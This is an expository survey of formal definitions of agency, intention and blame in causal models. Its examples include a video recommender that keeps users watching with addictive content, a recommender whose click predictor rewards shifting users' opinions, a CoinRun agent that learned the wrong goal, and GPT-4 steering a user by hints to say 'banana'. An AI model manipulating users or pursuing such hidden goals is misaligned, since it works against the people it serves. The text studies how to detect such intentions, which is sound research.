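Even a correctly estimated reaction rule can become outdated if payoffs change. Suppose the government charges B a tax of b²/2. B's best response becomes b = 40 − a/3, and in the new equilibrium A produces 48 and B produces 24. We could not derive B's new rule from a model fitted to past outputs, because such a model does not represent the profits that B maximises.

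Dadgostari and Nazemi also study a harder case, in which two or more variables affect each other linearly and we see only sensor readings that mix them in an unknown way. If we don't know which variables affect which, passive data give no information about how strongly they interact. We can recover these strengths from experiments that each alter one variable's mechanism, provided the sensors stay the same and we can match the responses across experiments. With d variables, this takes d such experiments, or d − 1 if the variable left out directly affects all the others, not counting any preliminary measurements of how the system responds.

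We may not need the whole model to estimate the effect of a small change. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) considers a web publisher that auctions advertising space. The paper assumes that the publisher adjusts its settings slowly enough for the system to stay at equilibrium, and estimates how a tiny change would have shifted that equilibrium. This accounts for effects that build up over weeks as users and advertisers respond, which treating auctions as independent trials would ignore.

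Such estimates may not hold for larger changes. Near the original equilibrium, each unit of extra cost lowers A's output by 2/3 and raises B's by 1/3. At a cost of 90, these rates would give outputs of −20 and 70, but A stops producing once its cost reaches 60, and B then produces 60. When there are several equilibria, behavior can change abruptly. In the shared project, raising A's payoff for working alone from 3 to 3.9 need not change what either firm does, but raising it above 4 ends the project.

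## Defining what an agent intends

The models so far predict what an agent will do and what will result, but they don't distinguish the results an agent acts to bring about from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy his neighbour Alice's car. He foresees both results, but only the payout is a reason to light the fire. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and defines intention within a structural causal influence model (SCIM).

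### Kinds of intent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three uses of the word. On Monday, Bob may intend to burn the garage on Friday, which is an intention for the future that he may never carry out. On Friday, he strikes a match intentionally. He also strikes it with the intention of collecting the insurance. Philosophers disagree about which of these explains the others. Ward and colleagues define only the third, the intention with which an agent acts, because it concerns the agent's reasons.

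Criminal law separates direct from oblique intent. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021), direct intent covers whatever a person aims at, including the means. In 1960 an English court found that a man who had bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official. Oblique intent covers side effects that a person knows to be virtually certain. The standard example is a man who blows up his own plane for the insurance. He doesn't want the passengers to die but knows they will, and in England this can be enough for murder. By the same standard, Bob obliquely intends to destroy Alice's car.

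Everyday language is less precise. Suppose somebody is paid to pump water into a house, learns that the water contains poison, and keeps pumping. According to the encyclopedia, this person poisons the inhabitants intentionally but does not intend to harm them. From here on, "intend" means direct intent unless stated otherwise.

Whether software can intend anything is a further question. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that courts routinely infer or impute intent to allocate blame and manage risk, so legal intent has never been simply a report of mental states. If so, a definition based on an agent's choices is closer to legal practice than it may seem.

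### Actual causes

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, build moral responsibility from three parts: causation, blameworthiness and intention.

The causation here is *actual causation*, which concerns whether one event caused another on a particular occasion. The obvious test is whether the second event would have happened but for the first, but backups defeat it. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle. If she hadn't thrown, Billy would have, and the bottle would have shattered anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore use a definition with three conditions. The event C = c is an actual cause of an outcome if:

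1. C = c and the outcome both happened;
2. for some other value of C, and some set of other variables held at the values they actually had, the outcome would not have happened;
3. no part of C = c meets the first two conditions by itself.

Billy did not in fact throw. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw was a cause.

Bob's decision is an actual cause of both the payout and the loss of the car, so we can't tell from causation alone which of them he intended.

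### Degrees of blame

Blameworthiness depends on what the agent believed before acting. For an action a, an alternative a′ and an outcome φ, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define its degree as

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N.

Here δ is how much more likely a makes the outcome than a′ does (or zero if a doesn't make it more likely), and c is the cost of an action. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less cost reduces blame. The agent's overall degree of blame for φ is the highest value over all alternatives a′.

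In one example, six people will die unless an agent pulls a lever. Pulling it can't help five of them but cuts the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. If pulling the lever has no cost, an agent who does nothing has a degree of blame of 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the others. If pulling it instead costs 6 and N is 10, the degree of blame for the sixth death is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

The probabilities need not be the agent's own. If a doctor sincerely thought a drug was safe but had never read the warnings about it, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the beliefs the doctor should have had.

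Under this definition, an agent can cause and intend a death without being to blame for it. In a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, but if Jones hadn't, Black would have tried to persuade him to shoot Smith instead. If Jones believed Black had a 90% chance of succeeding, his degree of blame is 0.1. If he was certain Black would succeed, it is 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result, partly because nobody could reasonably be certain of that.

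The formula also leaves out intention. If we don't count the lost insurance money as a cost of leaving the garage alone, Bob's degree of blame is 1 for both the car and the payout. People seem to take intention into account. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments with two agents, only one of whom intended the harm. Participants assigned more causality and blame to that agent, whether it was a human or an AI and however far it was from the outcome.

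### Sharing blame within a group

The formula also gives strange results for groups. Suppose 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten fishermen overfish. If each correctly expects ten others to overfish, each has a degree of blame close to 0, although together they killed all the fish.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, compare what happened with what a group could have achieved by coordinating. The formula stays the same, except that δ is now the fall in the probability of the bad outcome, and the costs include the cost of coordinating. They divide the group's blame among its members using the *Shapley value*, a rule from cooperative game theory. Each member's share is the amount they add to the group's blame when they join, averaged over all the orders in which members could join one at a time. Only the Shapley value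 satisfies three conditions that they consider reasonable: the shares add up to the total, members' names make no difference, and a member who adds more to every group gets at least as large a share.

A small invented case shows how this works. Three fishers, A, B and C, share a pond, and the fish die if two or more of them overfish. All three do, each certain that the others will. B can talk to both of the others, but A and C have no common language. Two fishers who can talk could agree to hold back at a total cost of 2, and N is 10. Then:

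- each fisher alone has a degree of blame of 0, and so do A and C as a pair;
- A and B together have 1 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8, and so do B and C;
- all three together also have 0.8, since they could do whatever a pair could do.

B's arrival makes an agreement possible in four of the six possible orders, and A's and C's in one each. B's share is therefore 4/6 × 0.8 = 0.53, while A and C get 0.13 each. If all three could talk to each other, each would get 0.27.

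A member's share of the blame can rise even as the group's blame falls. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a committee of seven that fails to pass a bill everybody wants. One member who voted no thought that members could have changed each other's votes through pressure. Given her beliefs, the group's degree of blame is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If she had thought such pressure less effective, the group's would be 0.317 and hers 0.079, because the group would have been less able to change the outcome and her own vote would have mattered more.

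Not everybody agrees that group blame can be divided. The philosopher David Cooper compared it to the taste of a stew, which can't be split up among the ingredients. Others define the group's blame differently. *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) defines it without degrees. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov, 2018) adds that a coalition must have known how to prevent the outcome. If A and B did not know that two fishers holding back would be enough, they are not to blame under this definition. In Friedenberg and Halpern's definition, ignorance can reduce blame only through the probabilities and costs.

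### Intending to influence a variable

To find out why an agent acted, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask what it would have done if it could have had some of the results anyway. They compare the action with a *reference set* of alternatives. An agent intends to influence a variable O by doing a if some set of variables Y, which includes O, has two properties:

- if the variables in Y were sure to take the values they would have under a, at least one alternative would be as good as a or better;
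- no smaller part of Y has this effect.

Some numbers for Bob show what these conditions do. Suppose the payout is worth 50 to him and the garage 30, and he would give up 5 to spare Alice's car. Lighting the fire gives him 50 − 30 − 5 = 15. If he does not light it, his utility depends on what we guarantee:

| Guaranteed anyway | Bob's utility without lighting the fire |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The insurance pays | 50 |
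| The garage burns down | 15 |
| The car is destroyed | −5 |
| The insurance pays and the car is destroyed | 45 |

Bob intends to get the payout, because if the money were guaranteed he would rather keep his garage. He also intends the garage to burn down, as a means to the payout, since a fire that started by itself would serve him just as well. He does not intend to destroy the car. The value in the last row is greater than 15, but guaranteeing the payout alone is enough to exceed 15, so the second condition excludes the car.

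The first condition uses a set of variables because an agent can have more reasons for an action than it needs. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who wants to help people, look generous and save tax. Suppose each benefit is worth 3 and the donation costs 4, so donating is worth 5 overall. If one benefit were guaranteed anyway, not donating would be worth only 3, but if any two were guaranteed, it would be worth 6 and the donor would stop donating. Any two benefits therefore form a minimal set, and the donor intends all three because each belongs to such a set. The donor doesn't want the charity's newsletter, which belongs to no minimal set and so isn't intended.

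Whether an agent intends an outcome can depend on how finely the model divides events into variables. In one version of the trolley problem, pulling a lever sends a runaway trolley into one person, whose body stops it before it reaches five others. Whoever pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death if the model has a separate variable for each, but intends the death too if one variable covers both.

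An agent can intend to influence a variable without intending every value that might result. A surgeon who performs a risky cancer operation intends to influence whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient to die if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore say that an agent *intends to bring about* O = o if it intends to influence O, thinks that o is possible given its action, and expects no other possible value of O to give higher utility. They acknowledge that the last requirement can be too strict. Someone who buys a lottery ticket might be happy with a smaller prize, and we would say that they hope to win the jackpot, not that they intend to.

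### Intending an outcome in a particular setting

Ward and colleagues keep the guarantee but apply it only in some settings of the exogenous variables. The SCIM now represents the agent's own beliefs. An agent that follows policy π *intentionally causes* the outcome of O in setting e if we can find a set of variables Y that includes O, a set of settings for each variable in Y, and an alternative policy π̂ in the reference set, such that:

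1. e is among the settings chosen for O;
2. if each variable in Y were sure to take, in its chosen settings, the value it would have under π, then π̂ would give at least as much expected utility as π;
3. no smaller selection of variables or settings would achieve this.

(O can also be several variables, in which case e must be among the settings for each of them.) The second condition is

𝔼_π[U] ≤ 𝔼_π̂[U_{Y_π|W}],

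where U is total utility, W is the collection of chosen settings, and the subscript on the right stands for the guarantee.

The second condition identifies the agent's reasons. If π̂ becomes just as good once we guarantee certain outcomes, those outcomes were why the agent preferred π. The larger set Y allows the definition to cover agents like the donor, and requiring Y to be minimal excludes side effects like the car.

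The settings let the definition exclude results that an agent wanted but got by luck. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, a spy sends false signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. Occasionally a signal doesn't get through, but the submarine picks a direction at random and hits the mines anyway. The spy wanted this result but did not cause it. The submarine would have hit the mines under any policy, so guaranteeing the result in that setting would change nothing, and a minimal set leaves the setting out.

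### The video recommender

Ward and colleagues' main example is a system that chooses videos for a user who prefers comedy or drama, with probability 1/2 each. The system knows the user's preference and can show a comedy, a drama or something addictive. The user watches anything that is addictive or matches their preference. The system's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise.

Two policies achieve the maximum of 1. The *addictive policy* shows everybody addictive videos, and the *helpful policy* matches each user's preference. Let the reference set contain two simpler policies, "always comedy" and "always drama":

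| Policy | Comedy fan | Drama fan | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addictive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always comedy | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Always comedy, with drama fans sure to watch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always drama | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Always drama, with comedy fans sure to watch | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Always comedy" becomes as good as the addictive policy if we guarantee that drama fans watch. Comedy fans already watch under "always comedy", so the minimal set of settings contains only the one where the user prefers drama. The system therefore intentionally causes drama fans to watch. The comparison with "always drama" gives the same result for comedy fans, so the system intends the user to watch in both settings. If the reference set had contained only one of the two alternatives, we would have found the intention for only half of users.

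The helpful policy also makes everybody watch, so every number in the table stays the same and this policy intends watching too. The two policies differ in how they get users to watch. If we add a variable for whether the video matches the user's preference, the helpful policy intends a match, because a guaranteed match would make drama fans watch under "always comedy". The addictive policy never produces a match, so it can't intend one.

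### The user who falls asleep

Now suppose each user has a 0.1 probability of falling asleep with the app running, and the system cannot influence this. Comedy and drama have probability 0.45 each. An awake user who watches does so for one hour, and the app runs for eight hours if the user is asleep. The system earns 1 per hour. The addictive policy then earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7, while "always comedy" earns 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.25.

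In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's terms, the system intends to influence viewing time. Under the addictive policy, viewing time is either one hour or eight, and eight is better. The system therefore intends to bring about the eight hours, which it cannot control, but not the single hour, which is all it gains by showing addictive videos.

Ward and colleagues' definition reverses both answers. Guaranteeing one hour from drama fans raises the value of "always comedy" from 1.25 to 1.7, so the system intends that hour. Sleeping users provide their eight hours under every policy, so guaranteeing those hours adds nothing, and the system does not intend them.

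The definition also gives the right answer for the surgeon without requiring the best outcome. If the patient would have died without the operation, guaranteeing survival in the settings where the operation succeeds gives the surgeon a reason not to operate, but guaranteeing death in the settings where it fails does not.

### Intended outcomes have the decision as a cause

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model. The idea is that a guarantee which changes nothing can't be part of a minimal set. Suppose the agent intentionally causes the outcome of O in setting e, and compare π with the alternative π̂:

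1. Apply all the other guarantees that are active in e, but not the one on O.
2. If O took the same value under π̂ as under π, the guarantee on O in e would be redundant. We could drop it, and the set would not be minimal.
3. O must therefore take a different value under π̂. The other guarantees only hold variables at the values they actually have under π, which the definition of actual causation allows. So the decision is an actual cause.

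The printed proof holds no other variables fixed. Ward and colleagues use the same reasoning to conclude that an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same under every policy. This is true when the outcome is a sufficient reason by itself, as with the sleeping user, but not in general.

Suzy's case is a counterexample under suitable payoffs. Suppose she gains 10 if the bottle shatters, gains 10 if Billy doesn't throw, and loses 5 if she throws. Billy throws only if she doesn't, so she gets 15 by throwing and 10 by not throwing. If the bottle were guaranteed to shatter, she would still get only 10 by not throwing. The same is true if Billy were guaranteed not to throw, because then nobody would break the bottle. If both were guaranteed, she would get 20 without throwing, which is more than the 15 she gets by throwing. She therefore intends both outcomes, although the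 bottle would have shattered whatever she did. The theorem still holds, because her throw is an actual cause of the bottle shattering once we hold Billy's behaviour fixed.

### The same graphical test as for control incentives

A graph allows an agent to intend an outcome of O if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through O to a utility. This is also the test for an instrumental control incentive, which exists when an agent's utility depends on how its decision changes a variable.

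The proof resembles the one for control incentives. If either half of the path is missing, guaranteeing O can't affect the agent's utility, so we could drop O from the set. If the path exists, Ward and colleagues use a model in which each variable along it copies the one before, as in the earlier proof. Suppose the agent makes the highest decision and the alternative is the lowest one. The agent then intentionally causes O to take its highest value, because guaranteeing that value would make the alternative just as good.

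Intention and instrumental control incentives can still differ in a particular model. Bob gets 15 by lighting the fire, but would get 20 if he could light it and have the car survive. There is an instrumental control incentive on the car, because the definition requires only that these two utilities differ. But Bob does not intend to destroy the car, because he would be better off if it survived. Intention also concerns the policy an agent actually follows, while an instrumental control incentive must exist under every optimal policy.

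### Ashton's requirements

Ashton sets out what a legal definition of intent for algorithms should achieve. The 2021 version has twelve requirements, and Ward and colleagues list seven:

| Requirement | Does Ward and colleagues' definition meet it? |
|---|---|
| The agent must foresee the result | Yes |
| The result need not be likely | Yes |
| Foresight depends on the agent's own beliefs | Yes |
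| Intent does not depend on success | Only if we consider every setting the agent thinks possible |
| Whoever intends an end intends the necessary means | Usually |
| Agents can obliquely intend side effects | No |
| Intending future results requires commitment to future actions | Only by treating the policy as fixed |

The theorem about causes covers the first and third requirements. In a much-discussed example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's own model, the pedestrian is a stranger whom he would rather not have hit, so he didn't intend this death.

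An agent can meet these requirements only if it has a model of its actions' consequences, and some systems learn by trial and error without one. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, under which a person intends a result if they want it, believe that their action might produce it, and act because of that belief. Training makes a model-free system more likely to repeat actions that led to the result, which resembles the second and third conditions. The paper concedes that "belief" may be too strong a word for this.

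An assassin's long-range shot, with only a 1% chance of hitting, illustrates the second requirement. If the death adds 1,000 to his utility and firing subtracts 1, shooting has an expected utility of 9. If the death were guaranteed in just the settings where the shot would hit, not shooting would have a higher expected utility, 10, so he intends the death.

But if the shot misses, the assassin has not intentionally caused a death in the actual setting. Ward and colleagues consider the fourth requirement met because intent depends on the agent's model rather than on reality. To cover attempts, however, we have to ask whether the assassin would intentionally cause the death in any setting he thinks possible. This test also covers someone who shoots a corpse believing it is a living person, which English law treats as attempted murder.

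With a small change to the model, an agent can intend an end without intending the means to it. Suppose Bob also enjoys lighting fires, which is worth 1 to him, and the model has a single utility variable. Lighting the fire gives him 16. If the garage burned down anyway, he would get only 15 by not lighting it, so that guarantee is no longer enough, but a guaranteed payout still is. Bob then intends to collect the insurance but not to burn down the garage, although neither can happen without the other. If we give his enjoyment a separate utility variable, it forms a minimal set with the burning garage, and he again intends to burn the garage down.

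Both definitions can also miss an outcome that the agent intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who assigns a utility of 10 each to good grades and a job, and needs the grades to get the job. Studying gets her both but lowers her utility by 1, leaving 19. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and she would get 20 without studying, so she would not study. If only the job were guaranteed, she would get 10 without studying, so she would still study. Both definitions therefore imply that she intends to get the grades but not the job. They solve this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which separates the value of the grades from their role in getting the job.

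Side effects need a separate definition. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) starts from a result the agent directly intends, and defines a side effect as obliquely intended if its probability is above some threshold, given either the action alone or the action and the intended result. The second condition covers a man who bombs a plane to collect insurance, using a bomb with only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably live, but they are certain to die if he collects the insurance. As written, neither condition requires the action to make the side effect more likely, so an agent would obliquely intend tomorrow's sunrise. Requiring the action to be an actual cause of the side effect would exclude the sunrise.

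Ward and colleagues meet the commitment requirement by defining intention for a whole policy, which already settles what the agent will do later. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) instead looks for commitment over time, using an "intention quotient" that measures how strongly an agent's behaviour serves a goal. A committed agent's quotient stays high until the agent believes it has achieved the goal or can no longer achieve it.

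### The choice of alternatives

An agent's reasons also depend on what else we think it might have done. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing her is worth 3, and working costs 1, for a total of 7. Compared with having no job, he intends both results, because if only one were guaranteed without the job, he would get at most 5 by not working. But if everybody had expected him to take another job with the same pay, which would have pleased his parents instead (worth 2 to him), the alternative would total 6. It would total 9 if his girlfriend were impressed anyway, so he intends only to impress her, and the money is no longer a reason because both jobs provide it.

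For the recommender, the choice of reference set can remove an intention. If we compare the addictive policy only with the helpful one, the two are equally good without guaranteeing any outcome, so the minimal set is empty and the system intends nothing. This makes some sense, since getting people to watch is no reason to prefer addictive videos to helpful ones. But an investigator who wants to know whether the system was trying to keep people watching would get the wrong answer. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, merely adding the helpful policy to the reference set has the same effect, because an action is compared with the best alternative in the set. Ward and colleagues' wording lets us compare with one alternative at a time, so "always comedy" and "always drama" still reveal the intention.

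Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a default such as doing nothing, or what society considers the moral choice. They accept that people may disagree about which alternatives to include.

### One decision by one agent

Ward and colleagues' definition covers a single decision. As with the tests for incentives, we can treat a whole policy as one decision, but then we can't tell which step carries out the intention.

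With several agents, we can fix everybody else's policy and treat the game as a SCIM for the remaining agent. What that agent intends can then depend on the equilibrium. In the job-market game, suppose everybody goes to university and the firm would reject anyone without a degree. A lazy worker gets 5 − 2 = 3 by going, but would stay away and get 5 if the job were guaranteed, so they go in order to be hired. Now suppose nobody goes and the firm would hire anyone, even without a degree. A worker who stays away does so only because university would lower their payoff, and does not intend to be hired.

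We would also have to decide whether the other agents know about the guarantee. If they do, it is a pre-policy intervention, and they may change their policies in response. Those changes could then make an alternative better, even if the guaranteed outcome was not among the agent's reasons.

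## Detecting agents and intentions from changes in behaviour

To work out what Bob intended, we had to know which variable was his decision, what he wanted and what he believed. We may know none of these things about an unfamiliar machine or organisation, but we may be able to change its surroundings and see whether it behaves differently. Researchers have based tests of agency and intention on such experiments.

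### A causal criterion for agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test for agency. By this test, an agent is something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm is an agent because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

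Definitions that consider only what a system actually does can mistake the rock for an agent. An earlier definition by Orseau and colleagues counts a system as an agent if citing an objective makes its behaviour much shorter to describe, and the objective "minimise the flow of water" describes the rock's behaviour rather well. This definition can also miss agents that make a single yes-or-no choice, because their behaviour is already so short to describe that no objective could shorten it. Definitions based on how a system would respond to a change avoid both problems.

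Whether a system is an agent depends on what we count as part of it. If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, so by this criterion the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, most systems that learn by trial and error stop adapting once training ends, but training in a changed environment would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

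### From experiments to a labelled graph

Kenton and colleagues turn the criterion into a procedure. It starts with a list of variables, none yet labelled as a decision or a utility, each with a mechanism variable representing how it is produced. We must be able to measure and set every variable and every mechanism. If the situation repeats, we can change a mechanism by making the same change in every round and waiting for the system to adjust. A change in a single later round changes only an ordinary variable, because the system has no chance to adapt.

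The procedure has three steps:

1. **Find the arrows.** For each pair of variables W and V, hold everything else fixed and change W. If V ever changes as a result, draw an arrow from W to V. Do the same for the mechanisms.
2. **Find the terminal arrows.** An arrow from W's mechanism to V's mechanism is *terminal* if V's mechanism still responds when W no longer affects anything else, but stops responding when V no longer affects anything else.
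3. **Label the variables.** For each terminal arrow, V is a decision and W is a utility. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

Step 2 separates what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. If W matters only because of its effects, the agent has no reason to respond to it once those effects are removed. The condition on V excludes mechanisms that respond for some reason other than V's consequences.

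Kenton and colleagues' simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose (X) only with probability p = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. Going right succeeds with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.7. The procedure compares what the mouse does under different values of p and q:

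| p (ends up where it chose) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Left |
| 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0.5 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.5 | Either |

The first three rows show that the mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese's location, so both mechanisms have arrows to the mechanism of D.

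To see whether the arrow from the ice is terminal, we make X irrelevant to U by setting q to 0.5. The mouse cares about its position only as a means to the cheese, so changing p now gives it no reason to change its choice, and the arrow is not terminal. U affects nothing else, so the arrow from its mechanism passes the test on W automatically. To test V, we make D irrelevant to X by setting p to 0.5. Moving the cheese then gives the mouse no reason to change its choice, so this arrow passes the test on V too and is terminal. The procedure therefore marks D as a decision, U as a utility and X as an ordinary variable.

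### When the procedure is reliable

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions:

- Directed paths connect each agent's decisions to its utilities, and no two agents share a utility.
- Agents learn of every change to a mechanism and respond with a subgame perfect equilibrium.
- When several rules are equally good, an agent always picks the same one.
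- Only decisions have mechanisms that respond for the sake of later effects.
- The experimenter can replace the function for any variable with any other deterministic function of its parents.

The mouse example shows why the third assumption is necessary. In the last row of the table, a mouse would lose nothing if it went right when q was 0.9 and left when q was 0.1. But the procedure would then detect a response where there should be none and would not identify D as a decision.

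The fifth assumption is easiest to meet in a software simulation, because an experimenter can reprogram a simulated floor but cannot make a real firm's customers respond to prices however she likes. Weaker conditions, such as having some change available that alters the agent's best policy, are enough to find a decision, but the procedure may then also mislabel other variables as decisions.

The procedure makes errors when the first assumption fails. If a robot helps a human and both have the same utility, the procedure assigns all the decisions to one agent. If an agent's decision affects only someone else's utility, the procedure labels both that decision and the agent's own utility as ordinary variables. The agent may still gain by committing to a rule that others respond to, but the second assumption excludes such commitments.

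### Errors that the experiments can reveal

Some of Kenton and colleagues' examples correct graphs that other researchers had drawn by hand. One such graph represents a proposal to reward a recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual clicks, so that it gains nothing by changing users' opinions. The graph has no path from the posts through later opinions to the reward, so the recommender seems to have no incentive to control opinions. But designers commonly fit the click predictor to data from past users. In that case, if posts started to change opinions in a different way, the predictor would change, and so would the recommender's policy. The recommender would then be adapting to its influence on opinions, even though the ordinary graph shows no reason for it to.

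The proposal was probably meant for another kind of predictor, but the ordinary graph is the same for both kinds. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical tests for incentives are reliable only if no mechanism except a decision rule responds to other mechanisms.

Another example is a learning system with two parts, a "critic" that predicts the reward from each action and an "actor" that takes the action with the highest prediction. If we treat only the critic as an agent, the graph implies that the system has no incentive to influence its environment, because the critic's utility depends only on how accurate its predictions are. This is wrong, since the whole system acts to get rewards. The procedure finds two agents, so a test designed for one agent doesn't apply. If we leave out the internal variables and model the whole system as one agent, the test correctly finds an incentive to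 influence the environment and the reward.

### Labels that depend on the choice of variables

The two-part system is one agent or two, depending on how much detail we include. The choice of variables can also change which variable is the decision. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer (B), the thermometer itself (T) and whether its readings are correct (C):

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
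|---|---|---|
| B, T and C | Blueprint | Correct readings |
| T and C | Thermometer | Correct readings |
| B and T | Blueprint | Thermometer |

If people started measuring temperature on a different scale, the designer would change the blueprint and the factory would produce a different thermometer. The thermometer therefore seems to be what adapts if the model leaves out the blueprint. If the model leaves out the readings, the thermometer seems to be the designer's goal.

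*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) generalises this point, arguing that whether a system is an agent depends on where we draw its boundary, which causal variables we use, what we count as pursuing a goal and which changes in behaviour we count as adaptation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. It proposes identifying agents by how they process information.

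The objection applies more to the labels than to the experiments behind them. People who disagree about whether the decision is the blueprint or the thermometer can still agree on what would happen if the temperature scale changed. But a law or safety rule that applied to "agents" would have to specify which variables to use.

### Behavioural intention

Ward and colleagues use the same kind of experiment to identify intentions. They represent an adaptive system as a *policy oracle* Γ, which maps each possible intervention on the system's environment to the policy the system would then follow. A policy oracle is *robustly optimal* if the policy it gives for each intervention maximises expected utility under that intervention.

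Their definition of intention from the agent's own model asks whether guaranteeing certain outcomes would make an alternative policy at least as good. *Behavioural intention* asks whether the guarantee would in fact change the system's policy. Let π = Γ(M) be its policy in the original environment M. The system behaviourally intends the outcome of O in setting e if there is a set of variables Y that includes O, and a collection W of settings for each of them that includes e for O, such that

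Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M_{Y_π|W}),

and no smaller selection of variables or settings is enough. The subscript stands for the guarantee, as in the earlier definition.

This definition does not refer to utility or beliefs. If Bob no longer sets fire to his garage when we guarantee him the insurance money, he intended to get the money. If he still sets the fire when we guarantee that Alice's car will be destroyed, destroying the car was not by itself his reason.

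### When the two definitions of intention agree

Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the system is robustly optimal and chooses π over an alternative only when π is strictly better. The proof relies on the fact that guaranteeing the outcomes π would produce anyway leaves the utility of π unchanged:

- If the system switches to an alternative under the guarantee, the alternative must be at least as good as π, since the system is optimal. That is what the other definition requires.
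- If the guarantee makes an alternative strictly better than π, an optimal system switches. If it makes the alternative exactly as good, the system switches because it chooses π only when π is strictly better.

The condition about ties matters for outcomes that are only a means to something else. With the earlier numbers, if Bob's garage were sure to burn down anyway, he would get 15 whether or not he lit the fire. If he still lit it out of habit, the behavioural test would wrongly indicate that he did not intend to burn down the garage. If striking the match left him even slightly worse off, he would not light the fire, and the test would give the right answer.

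Robust optimality is a much stronger condition. The system has to respond correctly to every intervention on the actual environment, which it can't do if its beliefs are badly wrong. The experimenter also has to describe the environment with the same variables the agent uses. The case of Louis, who ran over his uncle without recognising him, would meet neither requirement.

The definition applies to any system whose behaviour changes under intervention, even if it doesn't resemble a rational agent. Ward and colleagues accept this, and say that the better a system can be modelled as maximising utility, the more appropriate it is to attribute intentions to it.

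### A game agent and its coin

Ward and colleagues first applied the test to published results on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they placed a coin directly in front of the agent, it still went on to the end of the level. Guaranteeing that the agent would get the coin did not change its policy, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the policy, and the agent had instead learned to reach the end of the level.

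Another agent had trained on levels with coins in many places. When a coin was directly in front of it, this agent no longer headed for the end of the level, so it did intend to get the coin. During ordinary play, with the coin at the right end, the two agents could look the same.

A full test would also have to check whether the coin was one of several reasons that were sufficient only together. Ward and colleagues did not attempt this because there are too many combinations to check.

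### GPT-4 and the word "banana"

In the same 2024 paper, Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They treated the prompt as the environment and changed it to guarantee an outcome. They counted a change in the meaning of the reply as a change of policy.

In one test, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 agreed that a banana was a good choice. When the question mentioned an apple instead, GPT-4 still hinted at a banana. The test therefore implies that GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

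Ward and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 intended one outcome as a means to another. They told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, then moved on to "banana" once the user had said "monkey".

In another test, GPT-4 had no special instructions. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. This suggests that it had intended the user to get emergency help.

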